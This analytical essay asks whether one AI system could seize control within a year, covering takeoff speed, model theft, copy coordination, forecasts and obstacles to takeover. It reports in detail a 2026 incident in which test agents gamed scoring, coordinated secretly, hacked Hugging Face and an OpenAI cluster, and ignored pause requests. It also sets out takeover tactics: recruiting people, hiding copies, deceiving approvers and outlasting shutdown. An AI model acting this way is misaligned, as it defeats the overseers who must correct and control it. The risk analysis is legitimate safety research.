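"Ability" here means something like the amount of research a fixed number of chips can do. A system that does 90 times as much research isn't necessarily 90 times as good at persuasion or war.

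Yudkowsky made the same point in 2008 with a more extreme case. He imagined computer copies of human minds that run 10,000 times as fast as people, so that 50 minutes gives them about a year of thinking. If one country makes its copies 50 per cent faster and the others take 50 minutes to follow, its copies have most of a year of thinking time to find the next improvement. A 50-minute lead would make no difference if the researchers were human.

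The ratio also depends on whether growth continues. In the earlier growth model, if r is 0.5, the first doubling takes two weeks, and the follower starts three months after the leader, the leader's system will be about 7.5 times as good as the follower's when the follower starts. Three months after that, it will be less than twice as good, because the leader will have slowed down while the follower is still making the easy improvements. If r is 2, the leader will have finished the whole series of doublings before the follower starts. A lead therefore matters most if the loop of AI improving AI is strong, or if the leader acts during a brief spurt of growth.

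### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

The table assumes that the three-month lead stays at three months while everything speeds up. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed that AI would spread through the whole economy, as Hanson expects, and that the change would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At the time, he still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

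He began with military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could easily have beaten those of 30 years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the whole world. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times as fast. Technology companies often have leads of that length.

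He also answered the objection that one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Suppose ten projects each discover ten ideas a month, and all but one publish everything they find. The secretive project has 100 new ideas a month to work with and the others have 90 each, so it gets ahead even though it produces only a tenth of the ideas.

Kokotajlo later corrected a mistake in the step from the old lead to the new one in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage): he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. In the example, the secretive project is 120 ideas ahead after a year, and its competitors need 40 days to find that many. If all ten projects then become ten times as fast, the competitors need only four days. The secretive project would have to hoard ideas for almost eleven more months, at the new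 speed, to regain a 40-day lead.

He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. This describes projects that each make all their own progress. If most of the acceleration comes instead from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance hardly grows, so the gap in seconds shrinks.

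Whether one system pulls far ahead depends less on the size of today's lead than on how much of the coming acceleration happens inside one company. If the leader is 1.4 times ahead and all the acceleration comes from ideas that everyone shares, it will still be 1.4 times ahead when doublings take two weeks, but its lead in time will have shrunk from three months to one week. If each company makes all its own progress instead, the leader will be about 90 times ahead by then.

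Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought that a single corporation with 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to pull far ahead. This seems a reasonable guess about a company whose own models do its research, since its progress would speed up as its models improved. Its competitors would speed up too if it sold them those models, or if they had models nearly as good.

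### Leaks and theft

A leader's head start can't be longer than the time its rivals take to copy its best system. Suppose a competitor can always do that within a month. With doublings every two weeks, the leader would then be at most 4.5 times ahead, instead of the 90 times that a three-month lead would give.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that spies and departing employees may not get faster just because research does. A leak that takes three months is a serious loss when systems improve slowly. If they double in capability every two weeks, the stolen system will be about 90 times worse than the current one when it reaches the thief. Very fast progress would weaken Hanson's argument from copying, unless AI also made spying faster.

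The value of a theft also depends on what the thief takes. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to make a bomb, because it also had to produce the material. A stolen model is a file that works as soon as someone loads it onto enough chips. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo called it "quite plausible" that China would steal an American company's model. He said that security staff at the companies assume China has already got into their systems and could take what it really wanted.

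A thief with fewer chips than the leader could run fewer copies of a stolen model, and might not have the methods that produced it. The leader could therefore move ahead again. To keep up, the thief would have to steal repeatedly or use the stolen model for its own research.

### How large are the gaps now?

The ranking of the top AI systems keeps changing. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay from 2026, says insiders nearly all agreed that Anthropic had pulled ahead in late 2025 and early 2026, but calls its race with OpenAI "too close to call". The testing firm Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in late October 2026, when only selected users could try it. By 18 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were both ahead of Google's newest model, which suggests Google's lead had been small.

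Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind, but the gap is still short. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its capabilities index. With an eight-point lead, the closed models can complete tasks about three times as long. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

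Newer figures for particular skills are a little higher. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber skills in October, and at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September.

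These numbers depend on how the gap is measured. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train on public questions, intentionally or not, so public tests probably make trailing models look better than they are.

Most of these figures are also backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index and finds that in June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. Any estimate of how long an open-weight model will take to reach 60 is a forecast, and it could take longer than 3.4 months if the leaders are speeding up.

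Unreleased models make the public gaps an even less reliable measure of how far apart companies really are. If every company holds back its best model for four months, the public gaps still match the real ones. But if only the leader does this, a public gap of four months means a real gap of eight. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a company might now hold a breakthrough for six months before it appeared in a product. He thought this delay did not matter much at the present pace, but would be unacceptable once a company had fully automated its research.

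The companies' internal figures give some reason to expect the gap at the top to grow. Anthropic's index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, and OpenAI's by about 16. If both rates continued, Anthropic would gain almost 13 points on OpenAI in a year, more than the gap between open and closed models in the spring. Each company uses its own version of the index, so this comparison is rough, and rates like these have rarely lasted.

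### When do many copies count as one system?

A company that pulls ahead may run a million copies of its best model. The copies would act as one party in a takeover only if they worked towards the same goal, and sharing the same weights doesn't guarantee that. When AlphaZero taught itself chess, the same network played both sides, and each side tried to beat the other.

OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they produced a solution in less than four days, which shows that agents can work together on a very large scale. A human organisation of that size could hardly have begun to coordinate in that time. But this was an easy case for cooperation, because a proof satisfied both every agent's instructions and OpenAI's wishes. It is not evidence that the agents would have kept cooperating in a plan against OpenAI, which some of them could have reported, and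 there is little direct evidence on that harder case.

Whether copies would stay together probably depends most on what kind of aim training has given them. If a model aims for a particular change in the world, such as more computing power for its own family of models, every copy has the same aim, and it doesn't matter which of them achieves it. Bostrom had this situation in mind when he wrote that an AI's parts need not have preferences of their own. But if the model aims for a high score on whatever task it is doing, a copy assigned to check another copy's work can get a high score by reporting that copy.

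Copies also need to coordinate. Copies that share files or messages can agree on a plan, but people can read what they share if it is in plain language. Copies with no contact might still make the same choice if they had the same information, since they reason in the same way, but in practice their information differs. One copy may be writing code in a data centre while another answers a customer, and neither can easily tell whether the other has decided to act or whether the situation is a test.

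Developers can also deliberately make the copies differ, as Drexler noted. A frontier model in ordinary use is therefore somewhere between a single agent and a large workforce. Its copies could act together more easily than a company's human staff could, but a developer can do a lot to prevent this.

The usual argument that copying is a safeguard is weaker when a company steals a model than when it copies the ideas behind it. If a Chinese company stole an American model, the lead between the two companies would shrink, but the same model would then run in both countries. If the model had a harmful aim that the thieves failed to remove, it could pursue that aim from both places. Copying ideas is safer because a rival that uses them to train its own model gets a system that may have different aims.

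Rivals with different aims could also work together. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that several AIs might make a deal among themselves and ignore people, and Kokotajlo later came to take a joint revolt by several systems seriously. Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that AIs would rely on laws and property rights to keep the peace with each other, and would not want to weaken these by robbing people. A joint revolt would leave people just as badly off as a takeover by a single system. A small gap between the leading models is therefore a reason to doubt a single-system takeover, but only a weak reason to feel safe.

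### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. It also had the world's largest economy, but it did not take over the world. These advantages did not even stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, and the Americans and their allies responded by flying in food and coal.

One reason is that the lead was less useful than it sounds. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and slow bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet air defences. A member of Katja Grace's group noted that the Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took much of its territory and industry and destroyed much of its army in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities might not have defeated it, and its army could have overrun the rest of Europe in response.

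American leaders also had little wish to try. Their country had just finished a war, its voters wanted the soldiers home, and killing millions of people to prevent a possible future threat would have horrified many of them. Another member of the group argued that a country that is already safe and rich would not accept a 50 per cent chance of ruling the world if it also meant a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed.

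| What held the United States back | Would it hold back an AI? |
|---|---|
| Few bombs and slow production | Partly. A finished model can be running in huge numbers the same day, but only on the chips available. |
| An opponent that could survive an attack and hit back | Yes, at least until the AI controlled weapons and industry of its own. |
| Moral objections and public opinion | Only if training had given it similar values, or if it still needed people's consent. |
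| Fear of losing what it already had | Perhaps not. An AI that expected its developers to replace it would have less to lose. |
| The need for many people to agree | Less than for a government, if its copies shared an aim. |

The Soviet ability to survive and hit back is probably the most important of these reasons, and it applies to AI. A side that leads in one kind of power still has to overcome everything the other side has, and a company's best model begins with no army, factories or territory. Several of the other reasons depended on the leaders being human, and a misaligned AI might accept odds that no president would.

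A model that is ahead in AI research can also use its research ability to extend its lead, which the United States could not do with the bomb. American bombs did not help physicists design better ones, so the Soviet Union could catch up at its own pace. If each bomb had made the next one twice as powerful and twice as quick to build, the Soviet Union would have been hopelessly behind after four years, and the Americans might have been much more tempted to use their advantage.

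## Would the leading system try to take control, and could it succeed?

The United States never used its nuclear monopoly to take over the world, so a large lead doesn't by itself lead to a takeover. The leading AI system would also need aims that control would serve, and it would have to beat the people who control the power stations, chip factories and armies. In 2026, AI agents taking tests broke into other organisations' computers. This shows that models may ignore limits to finish a task, but nobody has caught one trying to take over. Some obstacles would only slow a system down, but others could stop it, especially its dependence on human workers and the presence of other AI systems that are nearly as capable.

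### Why power is useful for almost any aim

An AI whose only aim is to prove as many theorems as possible will prove more if it keeps running, has more computers, and nobody gives it a different aim. The same is true of an AI that aims to cure cancer or make a company rich. Bostrom and others concluded that capable systems with very different final aims would tend to seek the same few things along the way, including survival, resources and control over anyone who might interfere. On this argument, a system could try to take over without hating people or valuing power for its own sake.

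Aims can conflict even when they look compatible. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people will compete for energy.

Grace set out the argument to find gaps in it. One gap is that it describes a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever best serves one fixed measure of success. Real systems can push reliably towards a result without taking every opportunity to bring it about. A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature, and a cleverer one might also open the windows, but only a far more extreme system would build a mining empire to keep the room warm. Grace also doubted that customers would want systems at that extreme, since employers often prefer staff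 who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

She is right that the argument shows only what an ideal maximiser would do. How closely a trained model resembles one is an empirical question, and some later evidence counts against her. She wrote that if her objection held, demand might be mostly for systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, but it has since become clear that customers also want autonomous agents.

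### What training rewards

Christiano gives a more concrete reason to expect trouble, based on how developers train models. He helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, and he now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. In the first of his three Hinton Lectures, public talks on the risk of an AI takeover given in Toronto in November 2026, he argued that training produces models that seek high scores, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get those scores.

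A model that has to repair a program can earn a good score by repairing it or by altering the test that checks it. If the developers don't notice, training strengthens the habit of altering tests. If they catch and penalise only some of the cheating, training still rewards the rest, so the model may learn to cheat more carefully. The Polish technology site Spider's Web, in *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), compares this to a student who gets the exam answers instead of learning the subject.

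OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent assigned to recreate a piece of software found an unknown flaw in the testing system, copied the original software and received a high reward. Complex cheating of this general kind became more common during a training run for an experimental model, and the training then reinforced it.

Finished models also try to cheat. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so 7.8 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6 per cent, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. In at least half of its attempts, Sol had noticed the rule it was breaking.

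Getting from cheating to a takeover takes two more steps. First, on a hard enough task, the surest way to get a high score is to control the computers that do the scoring. Second, people would take back control once they found out, so a system trying to keep its score would have a reason to deceive them or prevent them from interfering.

Zvi Mowshowitz finds this reasoning sound but lists several ways events could stop short of a takeover. The system might collect its reward and lose interest in the computers. It might decide the risks were too great. People might also notice the problem in time to fix it.

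Whether the system would try to take control depends a lot on how far into the future its goals extend. An agent that cares only about its score on the current task may need to control the scoring computers for just an afternoon, while one that cares about all its future scores has a reason to lock people out permanently. There is little reason to expect training on short tasks to produce the second kind of agent, but companies want agents for longer and longer projects.

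### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident provided the best evidence so far of what a capable model does when it can't succeed honestly. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, with reduced safeguards so that it could measure their full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work without access to the internet or other agents. The set included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Agents stuck on those 198 did most of what followed.

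On 8 July, an agent that had judged its exercise impossible left a message in a storage system that other agents could reach. METR and Redwood Research later examined about 1,300 transcripts from that week. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the storage system as a message board to help each other cheat. Within four hours they had found a way to work out the answers without solving the exercises. They then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, because they had read that the scoring program would check how they had found each answer.

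About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They most often did so to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. They took control of some of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, but none of this raised their scores. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how an agent found its answer, so many of the agents could have stopped days earlier.

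Some of what the agents did resembles what Bostrom predicted. They divided up the work, and some turned from their own exercises to collecting passwords and access that might help the group. Others ended their own tests to gather information for the rest. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but that the goal was to find a solution. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

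The incident is also the closest thing yet to a test of whether copies of one model will cooperate against their developer's wishes. These copies cooperated, although nobody had set them up to. They were not well organised, and some ignored requests to pause and got in the way of others' work. The group also included another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

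Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. He thinks the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The investigation supports this. Agents tampered with records to fool the scoring program, but Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. The company first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, but it later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

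Without those two things, a system has very little motive for a takeover. The agents ignored rules that kept them from getting a test result, but they showed no interest in what the world would be like after the test. They still took control of a cluster, which is worrying because a more capable system might do far more damage for an equally trivial reason.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had similarly entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The company later found a fourth case. These cases were more excusable because the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet.

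In its September assessment, Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, and METR agreed to investigate independently.

An AI system could attempt a real takeover without meaning to rebel if it believed it was in an exercise, and this would be just as dangerous as a deliberate attempt. Models spend much of their training in artificial settings, and they may learn to treat real situations as artificial too.

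### Superintelligence or sheer numbers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the first superintelligence would win because it would be so much smarter than people. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares said that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, everyone will most likely die. This is the central claim of his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

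*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Sable escapes from its developer, makes money, and works through people who don't know whom they are working for. Eventually it spreads a disease that people need AI to treat, which leads them to give AI more and more computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this story. They argue that you can predict who will win without predicting how, just as you can predict that a top chess program will beat you without knowing its moves.

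The comparison with chess assumes that both sides start with equal pieces. A chess program with only a king and a few pawns will lose to a decent player with all the pieces, and an AI would start at a similar disadvantage. The disagreement is mostly about how much of a disadvantage intelligence can overcome, and the chess comparison doesn't help settle that.

On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to take control. He starts from an estimate of the cost of training a human-level system around 2036. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so its developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The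 copies could then earn money and pay for more computers. Karnofsky argues that we ought to be worried if that many skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

Chan and colleagues' more recent estimate is at least millions of automated researchers at one frontier developer. That would make an extraordinary company, but not yet a rival civilisation. Karnofsky's argument is also most convincing when AI systems all over the world join the takeover, including the ones people are relying on for help. In a takeover by a single system, only copies of one model would take part.

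In his second lecture, Christiano expects automated research to lead soon to billions of agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. He thinks they would have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers go as fast as they can. He thinks an out-of-control swarm of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

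Overthrowing one government is much less than taking control of the world, but a lot would depend on which government it was. A system that controlled the United States would have the most powerful armed forces in the world and a large share of the world's computing power. Taking over a small country would mostly draw attention to the system.

### People keep the machines running

Power stations need fuel and repairs, chips fail, and new chips come from factories with thousands of suppliers. People do most of this work, so a system that killed everybody before robots could replace them would soon stop running.

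In 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the American research institute RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate as possible means.

They concluded that even a nuclear war using every existing warhead would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction by the other two means, but thought it would be immensely difficult to bring about because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive.

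The RAND researchers found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of doing so
- control of important physical systems
- the ability to get people's help and avoid detection by persuading or deceiving them
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Causing human extinction is harder than taking control. A system could take control and leave most people alive, and would have good reason to if it needed their labour. RAND's findings are therefore strong evidence against scenarios in which an AI kills everyone within weeks, but much weaker evidence against those in which it takes control.

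A small group can rule a large one as long as enough people keep doing their jobs. In the early twentieth century, about a thousand senior officials administered British India's roughly 300 million people. They relied on a vast number of Indian clerks, police and soldiers, and British rule became much harder to sustain when many Indians stopped cooperating. An AI would need similar cooperation. Karnofsky suggests that it could recruit people with money, threats, deception or promises of better treatment later, and get them to rent property and servers in their own names.

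Sceptics doubt that an AI could win over enough people. Leaders such as Napoleon gained followers partly through their personal presence and their record of success, which would be hard to match by text or video. An AI that used a human figurehead would depend on that person's loyalty. Governments can also freeze bank accounts and blockade any territory an AI acquires.

One reply is that most cooperation doesn't require devotion. Plenty of people work for employers they have never met, and staff usually follow instructions that seem to come from the right person. This kind of cooperation may be enough to rent a warehouse or order equipment. It is less likely to be enough to get soldiers to act against their own government, because many of them will want to know who gave the order.

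An AI could also wait until people had built the robots it needed. Karnofsky expects companies and armies to put AI in charge of more and more robots, vehicles and weapons, because it will be profitable or useful. A system that behaved well in the meantime could acquire everything it needed legitimately. Waiting is probably the best answer to the problem of labour, but it is slow. People would have to build enough robots to run mines, electricity grids and chip factories, which could easily take longer than a year. Waiting would fit this scenario only if most of the robots were already at work when AI began doing AI research without people.

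### How long real experiments take

Many takeover stories depend on a new weapon or other technology, and developing one takes more than thinking. The number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but discoveries have not obviously come any faster. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first designs to full production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Some of the delay in such projects comes from budgets, politics and safety rules, which an AI working in secret could ignore, but it would still need materials, precise equipment and many rounds of testing.

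Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to calculate how much intelligence alone could speed up discovery. In this simple model, a researcher chooses which idea to test next, and a fraction r of the ideas would work. The researcher picks the best idea with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. The chance of choosing an idea that works is then:

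β + (1 − β)r

A more intelligent researcher has a higher β, but every test takes as long as before. The table compares an ordinary researcher (β = 0.1) with a superintelligent one (β = 0.9).

| Share of ideas that work | Ordinary researcher's chance | Superintelligent researcher's chance | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | None |
| Half | 55% | 95% | 1.7 times |
| 1 in 10 | 19% | 91% | 4.8 times |
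| 1 in 100 | 11% | 90% | 8.3 times |

Intelligence makes more difference when few ideas work than when most do, but the speed-up can't exceed nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), however rare good ideas become. Somebody also still has to carry out the tests. In one of Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were about a hundred times faster.

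The limit of nine is uncertain because it depends on the values Luuk chose. If ordinary researchers had a β of 0.001, the limit would be 900, and nobody knows how close human scientists come to always choosing the best experiment. The model also assumes that a researcher tests ideas one at a time, while an AI with enough laboratories could run many experiments at once. For AI research itself, the *TasteVal* results suggest that AI's advantage over human experts is fairly modest so far.

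The time each experiment takes is a firmer limit than the number of experiments needed. Intelligence can reduce the number of failed experiments, but it can't make cells grow at the speed of a computer program. Luuk thinks major breakthroughs in the physical world take months to years. If so, most takeovers that depend on inventing a new physical technology would be too slow for this scenario.

A system that uses only what already exists avoids most of this delay. Luuk accepts that purely digital trial and error can be very fast, as the Hugging Face agents demonstrated. They found passwords for some of the company's users on the internet on 10 July and were running commands on its servers the next day. A rapid takeover would therefore probably rely on hacking, persuasion and existing machines rather than new inventions.

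Luuk proposes requiring separate human approval, or a physical key, for the most dangerous actions. In the digital simulation, adding ten approval steps reduced the superintelligent researcher's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Such rules would also make it less useful to deceive one official, because others would have to agree. But the rules work only while they remain in force, and Luuk acknowledges that companies have a commercial reason to remove anything that slows their agents down.

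### Would anyone notice in time?

A system that took months to prepare a takeover would have to avoid detection throughout, and events in 2026 suggest that this might not be hard. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents overloaded the storage system and caused an outage, but the managers who dealt with it did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI deleted the board when it rebuilt the system, but agents created a new one on the day the work was finished.

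According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. An alert on 19 July led to an investigation, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Zvi blames a total lack of oversight and does not think the model worked hard to hide from OpenAI.

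Anthropic also had trouble finding its own cases. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's AI-assisted search of 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents.

Companies can correct much of this. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, and it is now using more computing power to monitor models' written reasoning. The agents in July discussed their plans openly, in words that investigators could later read. Better monitoring may work well against reckless agents but less well against a deceptive system, which would be harder to catch.

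People would also have to respond to what they noticed. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares a takeover to a civil war, in which people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance of winning. He also expects scattered incidents that don't persuade the world to stop using AI. Events in 2026 fit that prediction so far. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack and delayed some of its training, but kept selling other models.

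A system could improve its chances by waiting for a better opportunity, but developers replace their best models every few months, so a model that waits may lose its access to computers before it acts. It also gains nothing from a later takeover unless its successor has the same aims. A patient system therefore has a reason to interfere with its successor's training, which is one of the places where developers are most likely to look.

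Once people have noticed, they can try to switch the system off. Christiano argues that this is harder than it sounds, because people would need to know which machines to switch off and might hesitate if hospitals, banks and power companies depended on the same data centres. Karnofsky points out that copies could run on servers rented by human allies, or make a company's data centre appear to be doing its normal work. But a frontier model needs a lot of specialised chips, so there would be few copies outside the big data centres at first. A developer that shut down its own data centres within days would have a good chance of stopping the system, but a much worse chance if the system had been spreading for months.

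### Defenders have AI too

The leading system would face people who have AI of their own. IO+'s *AI agents on the loose* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used defensive AI to discover the break-in, then rebuilt the affected servers and replaced its passwords. This helped end the attack, but Mowshowitz notes that the agents had already succeeded and that the defenders' open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had not stopped them. Hugging Face had not arranged special access to the best closed models beforehand, so it defended itself with a weaker AI than the attackers were using.

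Defenders with equally good models would have done better. They can also search their own software for weaknesses before anyone attacks, and they can legally use far more computers than a system in hiding. An attacker needs only one way into each target, but to take over the world, an AI would have to get into thousands of well-defended places and stay there while people tried to remove it.

The usual reply is that the defenders' AI might change sides. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AI systems that all aimed to take over would not police one another. This is a serious problem when a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another. It is less of a problem when the defenders' models come from several companies and have different aims, because they would gain nothing from a rival's victory unless the rival offered them a deal. With such a deal,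 the takeover would be a joint one.

Defensive AI can therefore prevent a single-system takeover, as long as rivals stay close to the leader and people use their models for defence. If the leader were 90 times ahead in ability, its rivals' models might be little more use than GLM-5.2 was to Hugging Face.

### What would fit into a year?

| Obstacle | Best reply to it | Does it prevent a takeover or slow it? |
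|---|---|---|
| Machines need human workers | Rule through people, or wait for robots | It prevents a takeover that kills everyone first. Waiting for robots is usually too slow for this scenario. |
| Experiments take time | Use technology that already exists | It slows any takeover that needs new physical inventions, but has little effect on hacking or persuasion. |
| Dangerous actions need human approval | Deceive or bribe the people who approve them | It can prevent a takeover if several people must agree and nobody removes the rule. |
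| People may notice and switch it off | Hide, and spread copies to other computers | It can prevent a takeover if people act within days. After that it may only slow one. |
| Defenders have AI | Get far ahead, or make a deal with the other systems | It can prevent a takeover while rivals are close. |

Recruiting people, hiding copies and waiting for robots would make a takeover more likely to succeed, but they take time, so they would also make a rapid one less likely. A system could do some of this before the year begins, while people are still involved in AI research. But that system would be weaker, its developers would be watching more of its work, and it would have to pass its aims on to every model that replaced it.

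A system that had not prepared would have to go from running in a company's data centre to having irreversible control within months, using hacking, persuasion and whatever machines it could seize. It would still need millions of people to keep working afterwards.

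## What probabilities have forecasters given, and how do they add up?

Published estimates of the risk from AI range from zero to near certainty, but few are about the same event. Some forecasters estimate the chance that AI systems of any kind will take control, at any speed. Others estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or only that it will reach a certain level of ability by a certain date. None of the forecasts below is for a rapid takeover by a single system, so readers have to work out that probability from the others.

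### Forecasts from the second half of 2026

Christiano gave several estimates in November 2026 that are easy to mix up. The best known is about a 50 per cent chance of an AI takeover if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real chance is much lower because they won't go quite that fast. In an interview with Patel, which Zvi quotes at length, he said the risk over the next year was more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly more than 10 per cent if developers do nothing that slows them down. He also gave about a one in three chance that somebody will build superintelligence within a year on the present course.

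Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals are in charge of events as humans are today, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. Several different models acting together would count, and the takeover could take any length of time. He said his figures were not based on a quantitative model or reference class, and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

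The AI Futures Project's main forecasts are about capabilities rather than takeovers. Its milestones include a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research, and "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work. After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland moved his median date for the AI researcher (the date he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late) from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz reports that all the group's forecasters now expect that milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and that they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that the second will follow before 2028. Mowshowitz himself gives a little under a 50 per cent chance that the AI researcher will arrive in 2027. He thinks it possible but unlikely that people will lose control of the future that year.

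Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence is only about AI research. People who expect slower progress often accept that AI will automate that research, but doubt that it will then quickly master other fields, where data are harder to collect, and METR's report does not address that doubt. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. For the chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of that year to be 50 per cent, it would have to follow the superhuman researcher in time in five cases out of six. If it followed in only three cases out of ten, the chance would be 18 per cent.

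Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, gave later dates in August, before METR's report. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he expected AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and to beat all humans at any job in about 2033. His median estimate was that full automation would bring four or five years of progress in one year.

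The two dates are at least two years apart, but Greenblatt said that once AI fully automated AI research, he would expect the second milestone probably within a year. Both can be true, as the table illustrates using three equally likely futures with invented dates.

| Future | AI automates AI research | AI beats people at every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year |
| B | 2031 | 2036 | 5 years |
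| C | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |

The median dates are 2031 and 2033, but the median gap is only one year. Subtracting one median date from another can therefore make a takeoff look slower than the forecaster expects.

An automatic summary of the same Dwarkesh Podcast episode attributes to Greenblatt a 35 to 40 per cent chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040. The summary does not quote him giving that figure, so the figure is less reliable than the dates. It also covers every form of takeover, not only a rapid one by a single system.

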